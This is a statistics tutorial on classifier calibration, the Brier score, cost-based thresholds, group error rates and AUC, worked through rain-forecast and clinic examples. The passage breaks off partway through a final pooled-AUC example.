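# Calibration of probabilistic classifiers and its effect on threshold metrics and AUC

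## Scores, thresholds, calibration and discrimination

A probabilistic classifier is any procedure that gives each case a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the case is positive. A case is positive if the event of interest occurs, such as a borrower defaulting or a scan showing a tumour. Scores are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the cases scored 0.7 turn out positive. Discrimination here means how well the scores separate positives from negatives, not unfair treatment. A classifier can have either property without the other. This difference is important when people compare error rates between groups, because scores that are calibrated in every group can still produce more false alarms in one group than in another.

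Much of the theory comes from weather forecasting. Suppose a forecaster gives the next day's chance of rain each evening, and over 100 days she uses only three different probabilities.

| Score | Days | Days with rain | Dry days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| All | 100 | 30 | 70 |

It rained on 30 days of the 100, so the base rate, written π, is 0.3.

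### From scores to decisions

Someone who has to act on the forecast needs a yes or a no, so they choose a threshold t and "flag" every day with a score of t or more as a rain day. With t = 0.5, the forecaster's record gives the following counts, which form a confusion matrix.

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 (true positives) | 4 (false positives) |
| Not flagged | 14 (false negatives) | 66 (true negatives) |

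Discussions of classifiers often use three ratios from this table. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of rainy days that were flagged, 16/30 or 53%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of dry days that were flagged, 4/70 or about 6%. Precision is the share of flagged days on which it rained, 16/20 or 80%. The denominators are easy to mix up. TPR and FPR divide by the number of days with a given outcome, rain or no rain, while precision divides by the number of flagged days.

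All of these metrics change with the threshold. At t = 0.3, the days scored 0.4 are also classified as rain days, so the TPR rises to 80% (24 of 30), the FPR rises to 23% (16 of 70), and precision falls to 60% (24 of 40). The forecasts are the same as before, but the person using them has chosen a more cautious threshold.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows these trade-offs by plotting TPR against FPR for every possible threshold, from flagging nothing to flagging everything. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it as one number, the probability that a random positive scores above a random negative, with ties counting half. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) explained this interpretation to radiologists using 109 CT images, which a single reader had rated from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely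 abnormal). Pairing each of the 51 abnormal images with each of the 58 normal ones gives 2,958 pairs. The abnormal image had the higher rating in 2,642 of them, counting ties as half, so the AUC was 0.893.

The same count for the rain forecaster covers 30 × 70 = 2,100 pairs, each with one wet day and one dry day. It comes to 1,730, so the AUC is 1,730/2,100, or about 0.82. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is what chance would give. The CT reader gave ratings from 1 to 5 instead of probabilities, which was enough to compute an AUC because AUC depends only on the order of the scores.

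### What calibration means and how to see it

Write S for the score and Y for the outcome, 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative. A classifier is calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s

for every score s that it gives. The rain forecaster meets this exactly: it rained on 6 of the 60 days scored 0.1, on 8 of the 20 scored 0.4 and on 16 of the 20 scored 0.8.

Calibration is defined for collections of cases. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, points out that a single score of 0.7 differs from the outcome by 0.3 if the case is positive and by 0.7 if it is negative, whereas ten cases with that score are perfectly calibrated if seven are positive. Because the definition compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies, it does not require a "true" probability of rain for a particular Tuesday, a notion that some statisticians distrust.

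Meteorologists compared forecast probabilities with outcomes long before machine learning existed. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tabulated 85 rain forecasts against what followed and proposed what is now called the Brier score. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, split that score into parts, one of which measures calibration. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, gave the standard statement of what "well calibrated" means. He also proved that a forecaster whose probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability, must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run. Dawid thought this a problem for the theory of coherence, since no realistic forecaster is that confident and real forecasts are often poorly calibrated.

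A reliability diagram is the usual way to check. The horizontal axis carries the score and the vertical axis the observed frequency of positives among cases with that score. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal, points below it mean that the scores are too high, and points above it mean that they are too low. Brier's table shows how such a diagram looks when the forecasts are off:

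| Forecast chance of rain | Observed frequency of rain |
|---|---|
| 0.00–0.19 | 0.07 |
| 0.20–0.39 | 0.10 |
| 0.40–0.59 | 0.29 |
| 0.60–0.79 | 0.40 |
| 0.80–1.00 | 0.50 |

All five points fall below the diagonal when plotted at the middle of each range. They climb steadily, so higher forecasts went with more rain. The forecaster had ranked the chances of rain roughly correctly but on the wrong scale, and Brier concluded that it needed adjusting.

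Brier's table sorts the forecasts into five ranges, and most modern diagrams need a similar grouping because a typical model gives nearly every case a different score. The choice of ranges, or bins, can greatly change the diagram. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, from the summer of 2016. For one forecasting method, 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins produced three drastically different diagrams from the same data. The expected calibration error (ECE), a popular summary that averages the gap between score and frequency over bins, also depends on the choice of bins.

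Dimitriadis and colleagues remedy this by deriving the bins from the data. They fit the non-decreasing curve that best matches the outcomes, and the cases on each flat stretch of the curve form a bin. For rain forecasts from the European weather centre's ensemble system, which runs 52 simulations, every score between about 0.40 and 0.81 fell on one flat stretch, with an estimated rain frequency of 0.48. Taken at face value, this means a forecast of 0.8 from that system would have been far too high. But there were only 86 forecasts, so they also draw bands around the diagonal to show how far a perfectly calibrated forecaster would stray from it by chance. Without some allowance for chance, a reliability diagram is hard to interpret on a small sample.

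### Each property without the other

A forecaster who knows only that it rains on 30% of days, and so gives a 0.3 probability of rain every evening, is calibrated. Her AUC is 0.5 because every pair of a wet and a dry day is tied. No threshold separates wet days from dry ones, since a threshold at or below 0.3 flags every day and a higher one flags none. Dawid used this forecaster to show that good calibration is not sufficient for good forecasts.

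The opposite case arises if the three-number forecaster squares all her scores, so that 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 become 0.01, 0.16 and 0.64. The days stay in the same order, so the AUC is still 0.82. But the scores are no longer calibrated, because it rains on 40% of the days with a score of 0.16.

Like squaring, applying any strictly increasing function h to the scores leaves the AUC unchanged. The one-line proof in *proxymate* (2026) is that h(a) > h(b) exactly when a > b, so every comparison between a positive and a negative comes out as before. The function must be strictly increasing because one that merely never decreases, such as rounding to one decimal place, can create ties, and ties can change the AUC. AUC therefore cannot single out honest probabilities. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes that no set of reported scores can be the unique maximiser of expected AUC, since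 a different set with the same order and ties does equally well, so selecting models on AUC alone does not check their calibration.

Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. Given enough past outcomes, anyone can relabel the squared scores (reading 0.16 as 0.4, for example) without changing the underlying model, which is the idea behind recalibration. Relabelling the constant 0.3 cannot produce a forecast that separates wet days from dry ones. Zhu and Ebert give weather services the general rule that statistical correction can always enforce reliability but cannot improve resolution, the meteorologists' term for how well different forecasts pick out days with different outcomes.

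### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score measures calibration and discrimination together. It is the mean squared difference between score and outcome, so 0 is perfect and lower is better. (Brier's own version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every value and gives a maximum of 2.) Brier wanted a measure that would not tempt forecasters to state something other than what they believed. The squared error achieves this because its expected value is lowest only when the forecaster states the actual probability. Statisticians therefore call it a strictly proper scoring rule.

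Murphy's partition shows what goes into the number. Group the cases by score. Let n_k be the number of cases with score s_k, f_k the share of them that are positive, and N the total number of cases. Then

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty,

where

- reliability = Σ (n_k/N)(f_k − s_k)², the average squared distance of the points in the reliability diagram from the diagonal;
- resolution = Σ (n_k/N)(f_k − π)², the average squared distance of the same points from a horizontal line at the base rate;
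- uncertainty = π(1 − π), which depends on the events and not on the forecasts.

The name "reliability" is unfortunate, since a high value is bad. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* derives the terms in a way that makes them easier to remember. The derivation uses three Brier scores: one for the scores as issued, one for the same scores after replacing each s_k with the observed frequency f_k, and one for a constant forecast of π. Reliability is the amount by which the replacement lowers the Brier score. Resolution is the amount by which the Brier score after replacement is lower than that of the constant forecast, and uncertainty is the constant forecast's Brier score. Siegert also warns that if continuous scores are binned first, the three terms generally don't add up to the Brier score of the original forecasts, because the bin averages are in effect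 a new set of forecasts.

For a calibrated score the formula becomes much shorter. Reliability is zero, and since f_k = s_k, resolution is just the variance of the scores:

Brier score = π(1 − π) − Var(S).

Among cases with a calibrated score s, the expected squared error is s(1 − s). Averaging s − s² over all cases gives an expected Brier score of π − π² − Var(S), where π is the base rate. If two classifiers are calibrated on the same population, the one whose scores vary more around the base rate therefore has the better Brier score. Both must be calibrated for this to hold, because exaggerating calibrated scores also spreads them out but increases the reliability term of the Brier score.

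| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Three scores | 0 | 0.076 | 0.21 | 0.134 | 0.82 |
| Three scores, squared | 0.021 | 0.076 | 0.21 | 0.155 | 0.82 |

The squared scores are badly calibrated but still have a much lower Brier score than the perfectly calibrated constant. So a lower Brier score is not by itself evidence of better calibration, though people cite it as such. Assessing calibration requires looking at the terms of the Brier score separately.

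### Where the threshold comes from

In the example so far the threshold was arbitrary. If the costs of the two kinds of error are known, it need not be. Let c_FP be the cost of a false positive and c_FN the cost of a false negative, each measured as the extra loss over the right decision in the same circumstances. For a case with probability s of being positive, flagging has an expected extra cost of (1 − s)·c_FP, and not flagging has an expected extra cost of s·c_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when (1 − s)·c_FP ≤ s·c_FN, which rearranges to

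s ≥ t, with t = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold t is 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad, t is 0.1, and it makes sense to flag even some cases that are very probably negative.

Suppose the organiser of an open-air market can hire a tent for $300, and rain on an uncovered market loses $1,000. Hiring the tent on a dry day wastes $300, so c_FP = 300. Not hiring it on a wet day loses $1,000 but saves the $300 fee, so c_FN = 700 and t = 0.3. It is easy to set c_FN to 1,000 by mistake, but all costs must be measured from the same baseline. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, found a similar mistake in the cost table of a well-known German credit dataset, which gave a cost of 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one. The two costs should have been equal, because the bank has the same cash after refusing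 either customer.

The derivation treats s as the actual probability of a positive, so the rule is valid only for calibrated scores. With the original forecasts and t = 0.3, the organiser hires the tent on 40 days and has no tent on 6 rainy days, at a total cost of $18,000. With the squared forecasts and the same threshold, the days that scored 0.4 now score 0.16, so the organiser no longer hires the tent on those days. The organiser now hires it on 20 days and has no tent on 14 rainy days, which raises the total cost to $20,000 even though the two sets of forecasts have the same AUC.

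Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) give a formula for this loss in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*. When a miscalibrated score falls on the wrong side of the threshold t, the expected extra cost is (c_FP + c_FN) times the distance between the observed frequency for that score and t. Here that is $1,000 × (0.4 − 0.3), or $100 a day for 20 days. In all other cases the extra cost is zero. The scores of 0.01 and 0.64 are also miscalibrated, but the organiser would have made the same choices with calibrated scores. Those errors may well matter to a user with a different threshold.

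The organiser can either recalibrate the scores and keep t = 0.3, or keep the squared scores and lower the threshold to 0.3² = 0.09. Elkan recommended moving the threshold for naive Bayes classifiers, a simple family of models whose scores tend to rank cases correctly but to be too close to 0 or 1. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that the two methods lead to the same decisions as long as the observed frequency never falls as the score rises, and that both require an estimate of the calibration curve. They also prove that applying the threshold t to calibrated scores gives the best decisions possible from the score alone.

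### Calibration within groups, and information left unused

That last condition, seeing only the score, hides a good deal. Suppose a forecaster covers a coast and an inland valley, and look at the days on which she said 0.6:

- Coast: 100 days scored 0.6, rain on 80.
- Inland: 100 days scored 0.6, rain on 40.

Over the region as a whole it rained on 120 of 200 days, exactly 60%, and the reliability diagram shows a point on the diagonal. Yet the forecast was right for nobody. On the coast it was too low and inland it was too high. Calibration within groups is the stronger requirement that

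P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s

for every score s and every group g, so that a given score means the same probability in each group. It implies calibration overall, since a mixture of groups that each have a share s of positives also has a share s. The reverse implication fails, as the example shows. Lane describes a modified reliability diagram that splits each bin into two subgroups, chosen to differ as much as possible, to expose errors of this kind that cancel out. It needs access to the features of the cases, and the scores and outcomes alone will not do.

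Someone using a threshold of 0.5 would flag all 200 of those days, wrongly for the inland ones, where the chance of rain was 40%. Changing the threshold cannot fix this because the coastal and inland days have the same score, so any fix has to use the location.

The evaluator must also choose which groups to check for calibration. A score can be calibrated both on the coast and inland but miscalibrated in winter. Dawid gives an example based on time rather than location. A forecaster who each day states roughly the proportion of wet days so far will end up well calibrated overall, provided that proportion settles down. But if rain comes in spells, rain follows a wet day more often than she forecasts, because she makes no real use of the previous day's weather.

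More generally, a calibrated score accurately summarises some of the information about a case, but not necessarily all of it. Suppose the three-number forecaster stops distinguishing between her 0.1 days and her 0.4 days. It rained on 14 of those 80 days, so she now forecasts 0.175 for all of them and 0.8 for the rest. She is still perfectly calibrated, but her AUC drops from 0.82 to 0.74. The market organiser with t = 0.3 leaves all 80 days uncovered and pays $20,000, the same as with the squared scores. Recalibration can't help this time, because the scores are already calibrated. The underlying quantity is the variance of the true individual probabilities among cases that share a score, which Perez-Lebel and colleagues call grouping loss.

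Real models coarsen probabilities in the same way. In *Probabilistic Scores of Classifiers, Calibration is not Enough*, Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and colleagues (2024) fitted decision trees to simulated data for which they knew every true probability. A decision tree sorts cases into groups, called leaves, and gives every case in a leaf the same score. Their smallest tree had five leaves, so it could give only five different scores, however widely the true probabilities varied. Their largest had 1,908 leaves and overfitted, with scores concentrated near 0 and 1 even though the true probabilities were not. Calibration metrics assess only the scores a model gives, so a model with very few distinct scores can do well on them even when cases with quite different risks share a score.

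## A worked example: one calibrated score, two groups

Suppose a clinic scores 2,000 people for the probability that they have a disease and calls in everyone at or above a threshold for a follow-up test. Groups A and B each contain 1,000 of these people. The only possible scores are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and they are calibrated within each group, so in both A and B the disease is present in exactly 20% of people scored 0.2, 50% of those scored 0.5 and 80% of those scored 0.8. The groups differ only in how many people have each score.

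| Score | A: people | A: sick | A: healthy | B: people | B: sick | B: healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 200 | 40 | 160 | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 300 | 150 | 150 | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| 0.8 | 500 | 400 | 100 | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | 590 | 410 | 1,000 | 410 | 590 |

The base rates are 0.59 in A and 0.41 in B. The clinic considers missing a sick person 1.5 times as bad as testing a healthy one, so its threshold is t = 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.4, and it flags everyone who scores 0.5 or 0.8.

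| At t = 0.4 | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 550 | 310 |
| False positives | 250 | 190 |
| False negatives | 40 | 100 |
| True negatives | 160 | 400 |
| TPR | 550/590 = 0.93 | 310/410 = 0.76 |
| FPR | 250/410 = 0.61 | 190/590 = 0.32 |
| Precision | 550/800 = 0.69 | 310/500 = 0.62 |

A healthy person in group A is almost twice as likely to get a needless test as a healthy person in group B, and a sick person in B is more than three times as likely to be missed as a sick person in A. This happens even though a given score corresponds to the same chance of being sick in both groups and the clinic uses the same threshold for everyone.

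Which metrics differ between the groups also depends on the threshold. At t = 0.6 the clinic flags only the people who score 0.8, so precision is 0.8 in both groups, but the TPRs are 0.68 and 0.39, and the FPRs are 0.24 and 0.07.

### Threshold metrics follow from the score distribution

None of these numbers required a separate count of outcomes. Given calibration, the number of people at each score was enough. To put this generally, write f(s) for the density of scores in a group. A share s of the people at score s is positive, so

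- π = ∫₀¹ s f(s) ds
- TPR(t) = ∫ₜ¹ s f(s) ds / π
- FPR(t) = ∫ₜ¹ (1 − s) f(s) ds / (1 − π)
- precision(t) = ∫ₜ¹ s f(s) ds / ∫ₜ¹ f(s) ds

With three scores, the integrals become sums. In group A, for example, the FPR is (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2)/0.41 = 0.25/0.41. Precision is the average score of the people flagged.

Two groups with the same score distribution therefore have the same metrics at every threshold, and two groups with different distributions usually don't. The base rate is the mean of the distribution, so groups with different base rates must have different distributions. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, add that the mean stays the same whatever features a model uses, while the shape around the mean depends on how well those features predict the outcome. With uninformative features the scores bunch near the base rate, and with very informative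 ones they spread towards 0 and 1. (Corbett-Davies and Goel use "calibration" in a weaker sense, in which people with the same score need only have the same outcome rate in every group, whatever that rate is. The formulas above need the rate to equal the score.)

### Infra-marginality

To see where the gap in false positive rates comes from, take only the healthy people and look at their scores.

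| Score | Share of A's healthy people | Share of B's healthy people | Flagged at t = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 39% | 68% | No |
| 0.5 | 37% | 25% | Yes |
| 0.8 | 24% | 7% | Yes |

The clinic handles healthy people from A and B the same way if they have the same score. The FPRs differ because a larger share of A's healthy people have high scores. If A's healthy people had the same distribution of scores as B's, A's FPR would be 0.32 too.

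Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. A threshold sets a standard for people at the margin, whose scores are close to it. The FPR averages over all the healthy people in a group, including many whose scores are far from the threshold, so it can differ between groups that face the same standard.

For the same reason, two groups can have similar error rates even when the clinic applies different standards to them. Suppose the clinic flags people in A from 0.6 and people in B from 0.4. Someone with a score of 0.5 gets the test in B but not in A, although the risk is the same. The FPRs are 0.24 in A and 0.32 in B, much closer than under the common threshold. The TPRs, 0.68 and 0.76, are closer too. An auditor who looked only at error rates would therefore prefer this policy. But the lowest-scoring people the clinic flags have an 80% chance of disease in A and a 50% chance in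 B, whereas under the common threshold the chance is 50% in both groups.

The FPR can also change even if the clinic treats no one differently. If it starts scoring another 400 people from A, all at 0.2, it flags none of them, but A's FPR falls from 0.61 to 0.34 because the group now contains 320 more healthy people. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a similar effect in the courts. If prosecutors begin to pursue minor drug offences that mostly involve Black people, many low-risk defendants enter the courts and are released before trial. The FPR for Black defendants falls, although the policy arguably harms Black people.

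Real risk distributions produce the same effect. In an expanded version of the paper under the same title, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) estimated diabetes risk from age, body mass index and race for about 15,000 US adults. With a screening threshold of 1.5%, the false positive rate was 79% for Asian Americans and 67% for White Americans. The rates of diabetes were much closer, at 11% and 9%. The false positive rate depends on how much of each group's risk distribution lies above 1.5%, and a small difference in means is a poor guide to that.

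Corbett-Davies and colleagues also prove that such gaps are the normal case. For almost every set of group risk distributions with densities, no decision rule that maximises expected benefit gives the groups equal false positive rates. "Almost every" is a technical term, but the idea is simple: two curves would have to match in one particular respect, and a small change to either of them would undo the match. (The impossibility theorems that grew out of the dispute over the COMPAS recidivism score make a related point about base rates.)

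### The price of equal false positive rates

Suppose a regulator nevertheless requires equal false positive rates, and the clinic lowers A's rate to B's 32.2%. That allows 132 false positives in A instead of 250. Healthy people who score 0.8 make up 100 of these, leaving 32 from the 150 healthy people who score 0.5. The clinic can therefore flag only about 21% of the 300 people in A who score 0.5, perhaps choosing them by lottery.

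The other 236 people at that score no longer get the test. Half of them are sick, so the clinic misses about 118 more sick people and avoids about 118 false alarms. If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of loss and a missed sick person as 1.5, the change adds 118 × 1.5 − 118, or about 59 units, and raises the total loss from errors in A from 310 to 369. The added loss falls on A, the group with the higher FPR, because the test benefits the people in A who need it.

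Raising B's FPR to A's level would cause a larger loss. The clinic would have to flag about 212 of the people in B who score 0.2. This would find 42 more sick people but add 170 false alarms, for a net loss of about 106 units.

Equalising one metric does not equalise the others either. After the cheaper change, the TPRs are fairly close, at 0.73 in A and 0.76 in B, but precision is 0.77 in A and 0.62 in B, a gap twice as large as before.

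With continuous scores, the least harmful way to equalise the rates usually moves both thresholds, because reversing decisions about people very close to the original threshold does little harm. In an example that Corbett-Davies and Goel built from real data on criminal defendants, a common threshold of 25% was replaced by thresholds of 17% for one group and 31% for the other. Both groups can be worse off as a result. The group with the 17% threshold faces a standard that is too strict. The group with the 31% threshold faces one that is too lenient, which harms its members if they are the likely victims of crimes by people released.

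These calculations assume that an error is equally harmful whoever suffers it, and that a decision about one person doesn't affect others. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that different thresholds may be justified where these assumptions fail. For example, a lender might relax its standard for one group to improve the long-run distribution of wealth. But the right thresholds would then depend on the harms and benefits involved, and there is no particular reason to expect those thresholds to equalise false positive rates.

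### A less informative score can have a lower false positive rate

A calibrated score with a common threshold can still be unfair. A gap in error rates between groups comes from their score distributions, which depend on the information available to the model as well as on the groups themselves.

Suppose the clinic loses the test result that separates A's people at 0.2 from those at 0.5. Of those 500 people, 190 are sick, so their calibrated score is now 0.38, just below the threshold. In A, the clinic now flags only the people at 0.8. A's false positive rate falls from 0.61 to 0.24, below B's, but the number of sick people the clinic misses rises from 40 to 190. By the clinic's own costs, the total for A rises from 310 to 385, so the lower FPR does not mean that the score has improved.

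Corbett-Davies and Goel similarly averaged the scores of progressively larger sets of low-risk and high-risk Black defendants, which keeps the scores calibrated but discards information. The false positive rates of Black and White defendants became equal only when the AUC for Black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than chance.

Losing information can also raise the false positive rate. If the clinic knew nothing about the people in B except their group, it would score them all at 0.41 and flag them all, raising B's false positive rate from 0.32 to 1. Where a flag is harmful, ignoring information can be a way to treat people unfairly. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that bases its risk estimates only on an applicant's postal district. If Black and White applicants from the same district default equally often, a given score implies the same risk for both groups,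 yet the bank can use the scores to turn away creditworthy Black applicants who live in districts with high default rates. This resembles redlining, the illegal refusal of loans to certain neighbourhoods.

Even when a model is calibrated in every group, an investigator has reason to ask whether it uses equally good information about each group. A model that predicted every outcome perfectly would have a false positive rate of 0 in every group, whatever the base rates.

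### Thresholds that maximise F1

Many practitioners choose a threshold by maximising F1 instead of weighing costs. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and TPR:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The denominator equals the number of people flagged plus the number of positives. Flagging n more people with a calibrated score of s therefore adds 2sn to the numerator, on average, and n to the denominator. This raises the ratio if 2s is greater than the current F1 and lowers it if 2s is smaller. The best policy is to work down from the highest score and stop when the score reaches half of the F1 achieved so far. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved this result: for calibrated scores, the optimal threshold is half the best F1.

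| People flagged | F1 in A | F1 in B |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.8 only | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Scores 0.5 and 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Everyone | 0.74 | 0.58 |

The best F1 is 0.79 in A and 0.68 in B, so the optimal thresholds are about 0.40 and 0.34. Nobody in the example scores between 0.2 and 0.5, so both thresholds flag the same people as before. But a new patient with a score of 0.36 would get the test in B and not in A.

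Under the cost formula, a threshold of 0.40 is right if a missed case is about 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm, and a threshold of 0.34 is right if it is about 1.9 times as bad. Maximising F1 separately in each group therefore gives missed cases more weight relative to false alarms in B than in A, though the clinic never decided that it should.

Lipton and colleagues point out that the same dependence arises between batches of data. A case with a probability of 0.1 is flagged if it has the highest score in its batch. But if all the other cases in a large batch score 0.5, the best F1 is close to 2/3 and the threshold is close to 1/3, so the same case is not flagged.

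Lipton and colleagues also prove that if a classifier gives every case the same score, flagging every case maximises expected F1, however rare positives are. This matters for systems that assign many labels and average the F1 over labels. They studied a model that tagged medical articles with 26,853 subject terms. For a rare term that the model could no longer predict, maximising the average F1 led it to apply the term frequently.

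### Estimating the metrics without outcomes

Outcomes are often observed late or not at all. A lender, for example, may wait years to find out who defaults. The formulas for TPR, FPR and precision use only the scores, so anyone who trusts the calibration can estimate these metrics before the outcomes are known.

Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, turn this into a method for monitoring models. The expected number of true positives is the sum of the scores of the flagged cases, and the expected number of false positives is the sum of one minus those scores. The same sums over the unflagged cases give the expected false and true negatives, respectively. The scores of A's 800 flagged people add up to 550, so the expected counts are 550 true positives and 250 false positives.

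The method also gives a margin of error. If the outcomes are independent, the number of true positives follows a Poisson binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in trials with different probabilities of success. Its variance is the sum of s(1 − s) over the flagged people. In group A the variance is 155, so the standard deviation is about 12 people. In repeated samples of people with the same scores, A's precision would fall between about 0.66 and 0.72 about 95% of the time.

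All of this depends on the scores being calibrated for the people the clinic scores now. Suppose the disease changes so that only 30% of the people in B with a score of 0.5 are sick. The true precision in B falls to (90 + 160)/500 = 0.50, but the estimate stays at 0.62 because it uses only the scores, which have not changed.

Calibration can fail when the mix of cases changes, even if the relation between features and outcomes stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The forecaster said 0.6 both on the coast, where it rained on 80% of the days with that forecast, and inland, where it rained on 40%. The forecasts were calibrated overall only because the two kinds of day were equally common. If next season has 50 such days on the coast and 150 inland, it will rain on 100 of the 200, so 0.6 will be too high overall. *Confidence-based monitoring* (Kivimäki, 2025) notes that calibration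 typically deteriorates under covariate shift, which harms earlier estimators that rely on scores. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) proposes adapting the calibration to the new mix before estimating performance.

Sandoval and Topcu (2026) apply calibration to safety classifiers, which block unsafe exchanges with language models. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, they trained small models to estimate, from a classifier's internal state, the probability that each of its verdicts is wrong under the operator's policy. As long as those probabilities are calibrated to current traffic, averaging them gives an estimate of the classifier's error rate without labels. The researchers monitor counts derived from the probabilities for drift and collect new labels when an alarm goes off. In tests, the monitor detected all ten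 kinds of harmful content that were absent from the estimator's training data, typically when the new material made up about 11.5% of traffic. Sandoval and Topcu caution that the monitor can miss changes that leave the counts the same. The estimates are easier to defend as an alarm than as a final measurement, because an alarm leads to new labels, which show whether the calibration still holds.

### AUC measures how spread out calibrated scores are

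AUC has no threshold, but for a calibrated score it too follows from the score distribution. Pick two people at random from one group, and call their scores S and S′. If S is the higher score, then

- with probability S(1 − S′), the higher-scoring person is sick and the other healthy, and the score ranks them correctly;
- with probability S′(1 − S), it is the other way round, and the score ranks them wrongly.

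The difference between these probabilities is S − S′. Averaged over all pairs, correct rankings therefore exceed wrong ones by E|S − S′|, the mean absolute difference between two random scores. The chance that a random pair contains one sick and one healthy person is 2π(1 − π). Dividing by it gives the excess among the pairs that count towards AUC, which is AUC − (1 − AUC), or 2·AUC − 1. Hence

AUC = 1/2 + E|S − S′| / (4π(1 − π)).

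Tied pairs contribute nothing to the excess, which is the same as counting each as half correct.

In group A, a random pair has scores 0.2 and 0.5 with probability 0.12, scores 0.5 and 0.8 with probability 0.30, and scores 0.2 and 0.8 with probability 0.20. The mean absolute difference is 0.12 × 0.3 + 0.30 × 0.3 + 0.20 × 0.6 = 0.246. Dividing this by 4 × 0.59 × 0.41 = 0.968 gives 0.254, so the AUC is 0.5 + 0.254 = 0.754. Counting directly gives the same answer, since the positive has the higher score in 182,450 of the 241,900 positive-negative pairs, with ties counted as half. Group B has the same distribution as A with the numbers of people at 0.2 and 0.8 swapped, so its AUC is also 0.754.

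A version of this identity appears in actuarial work. Wüthrich (2022), in *Model Selection with Gini Indices under Auto-Calibration*, studies the Gini index, which insurers and lenders use to compare models. Actuaries call calibration "auto-calibration", and in insurance it means that the people who pay a given premium cost the insurer that much on average, so no price band subsidises another. Wüthrich shows that for a calibrated model, the Gini index of predictive performance is a rescaled version of the economists' Gini index of inequality, applied to the model's own predictions. For a yes-or-no outcome, the index of performance equals E|S − S′| / (2π(1 − π)). *Calibration of Machine Learning Classifiers for Probability of Default Modelling* (2017) gives the same index as 2·AUC − 1. Equating the two expressions gives the identity above, so the AUC of a calibrated score in effect measures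 how unequally the model distributes risk among people.

Wüthrich also proves that among calibrated models, the one that assigns each case its true probability given the features has the highest Gini index. So AUC is a sound way to choose between models on the same population once they are all calibrated, though it does not measure calibration.

AUC can differ between groups even when the score is calibrated in each. Suppose a third group, C, has 100 people at 0.2, 800 at 0.5 and 100 at 0.8, all exactly calibrated. Its base rate is 0.5 and its mean absolute difference is only 0.108, so its AUC is 0.61, far below the 0.754 of the other groups. A score of 0.5 still means 50% in C, but most people there have that score. They may face similar risks, or the model may lack the features that would tell them apart. The identity gives the same AUC in both cases, so finding out requires better data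 about the people in C.

Groups with equal AUCs can have different error rates. A and B have the same AUC and the same Brier score (0.187), but at t = 0.4 one group's false positive rate is almost twice the other's.

### The four parts of pooled AUC

The AUC for all 2,000 people together is 0.773, higher than in either group. The 1,000 sick and 1,000 healthy people form a million pairs of one sick and one healthy person, and these pairs fall into four kinds.

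| Sick person from | Healthy person from | Pairs | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 241,900 | 0.754 |
| B | B | 241,900 | 0.754 |
| A | B | 348,100 | 0.883 |
| B | A | 168,100 | 0.600 |
| Either | Either | 1,000,000 | 0.773 |

Pooled AUC is the average of the four, weighted by the number of pairs. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, stated this decomposition and named the cross-group terms xAUC. Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, state it for any number of groups and recommend it for finding weaknesses that are not visible in a single figure. In their example of six cases in two clusters, the pooled AUC is 0.889, although the AUC within one cluster is only 0.5.

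The cross-group terms differ because A's scores are generally higher. A sick person from A usually scores higher than a healthy person from B, but a sick person from B often scores lower than a healthy person from A. More than half of all pairs are cross-group, and the first kind is twice as common as the second, so the pooled AUC is above 0.754.

A more extreme example shows how much of a pooled AUC can come from differences between groups. Two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 0.9 and 0.1, and each person's score is their group's base rate. The scores are calibrated within each group, but everyone in a group has the same score, so each within-group AUC is 0.5.

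- In 810,000 of the million pairs, the sick person comes from the high-risk group and the healthy person from the low-risk group. The score ranks all of these correctly.
- In 10,000 pairs it is the reverse, and the score ranks all of them wrongly.
- The other 180,000 pairs are ties within a group and count as half.

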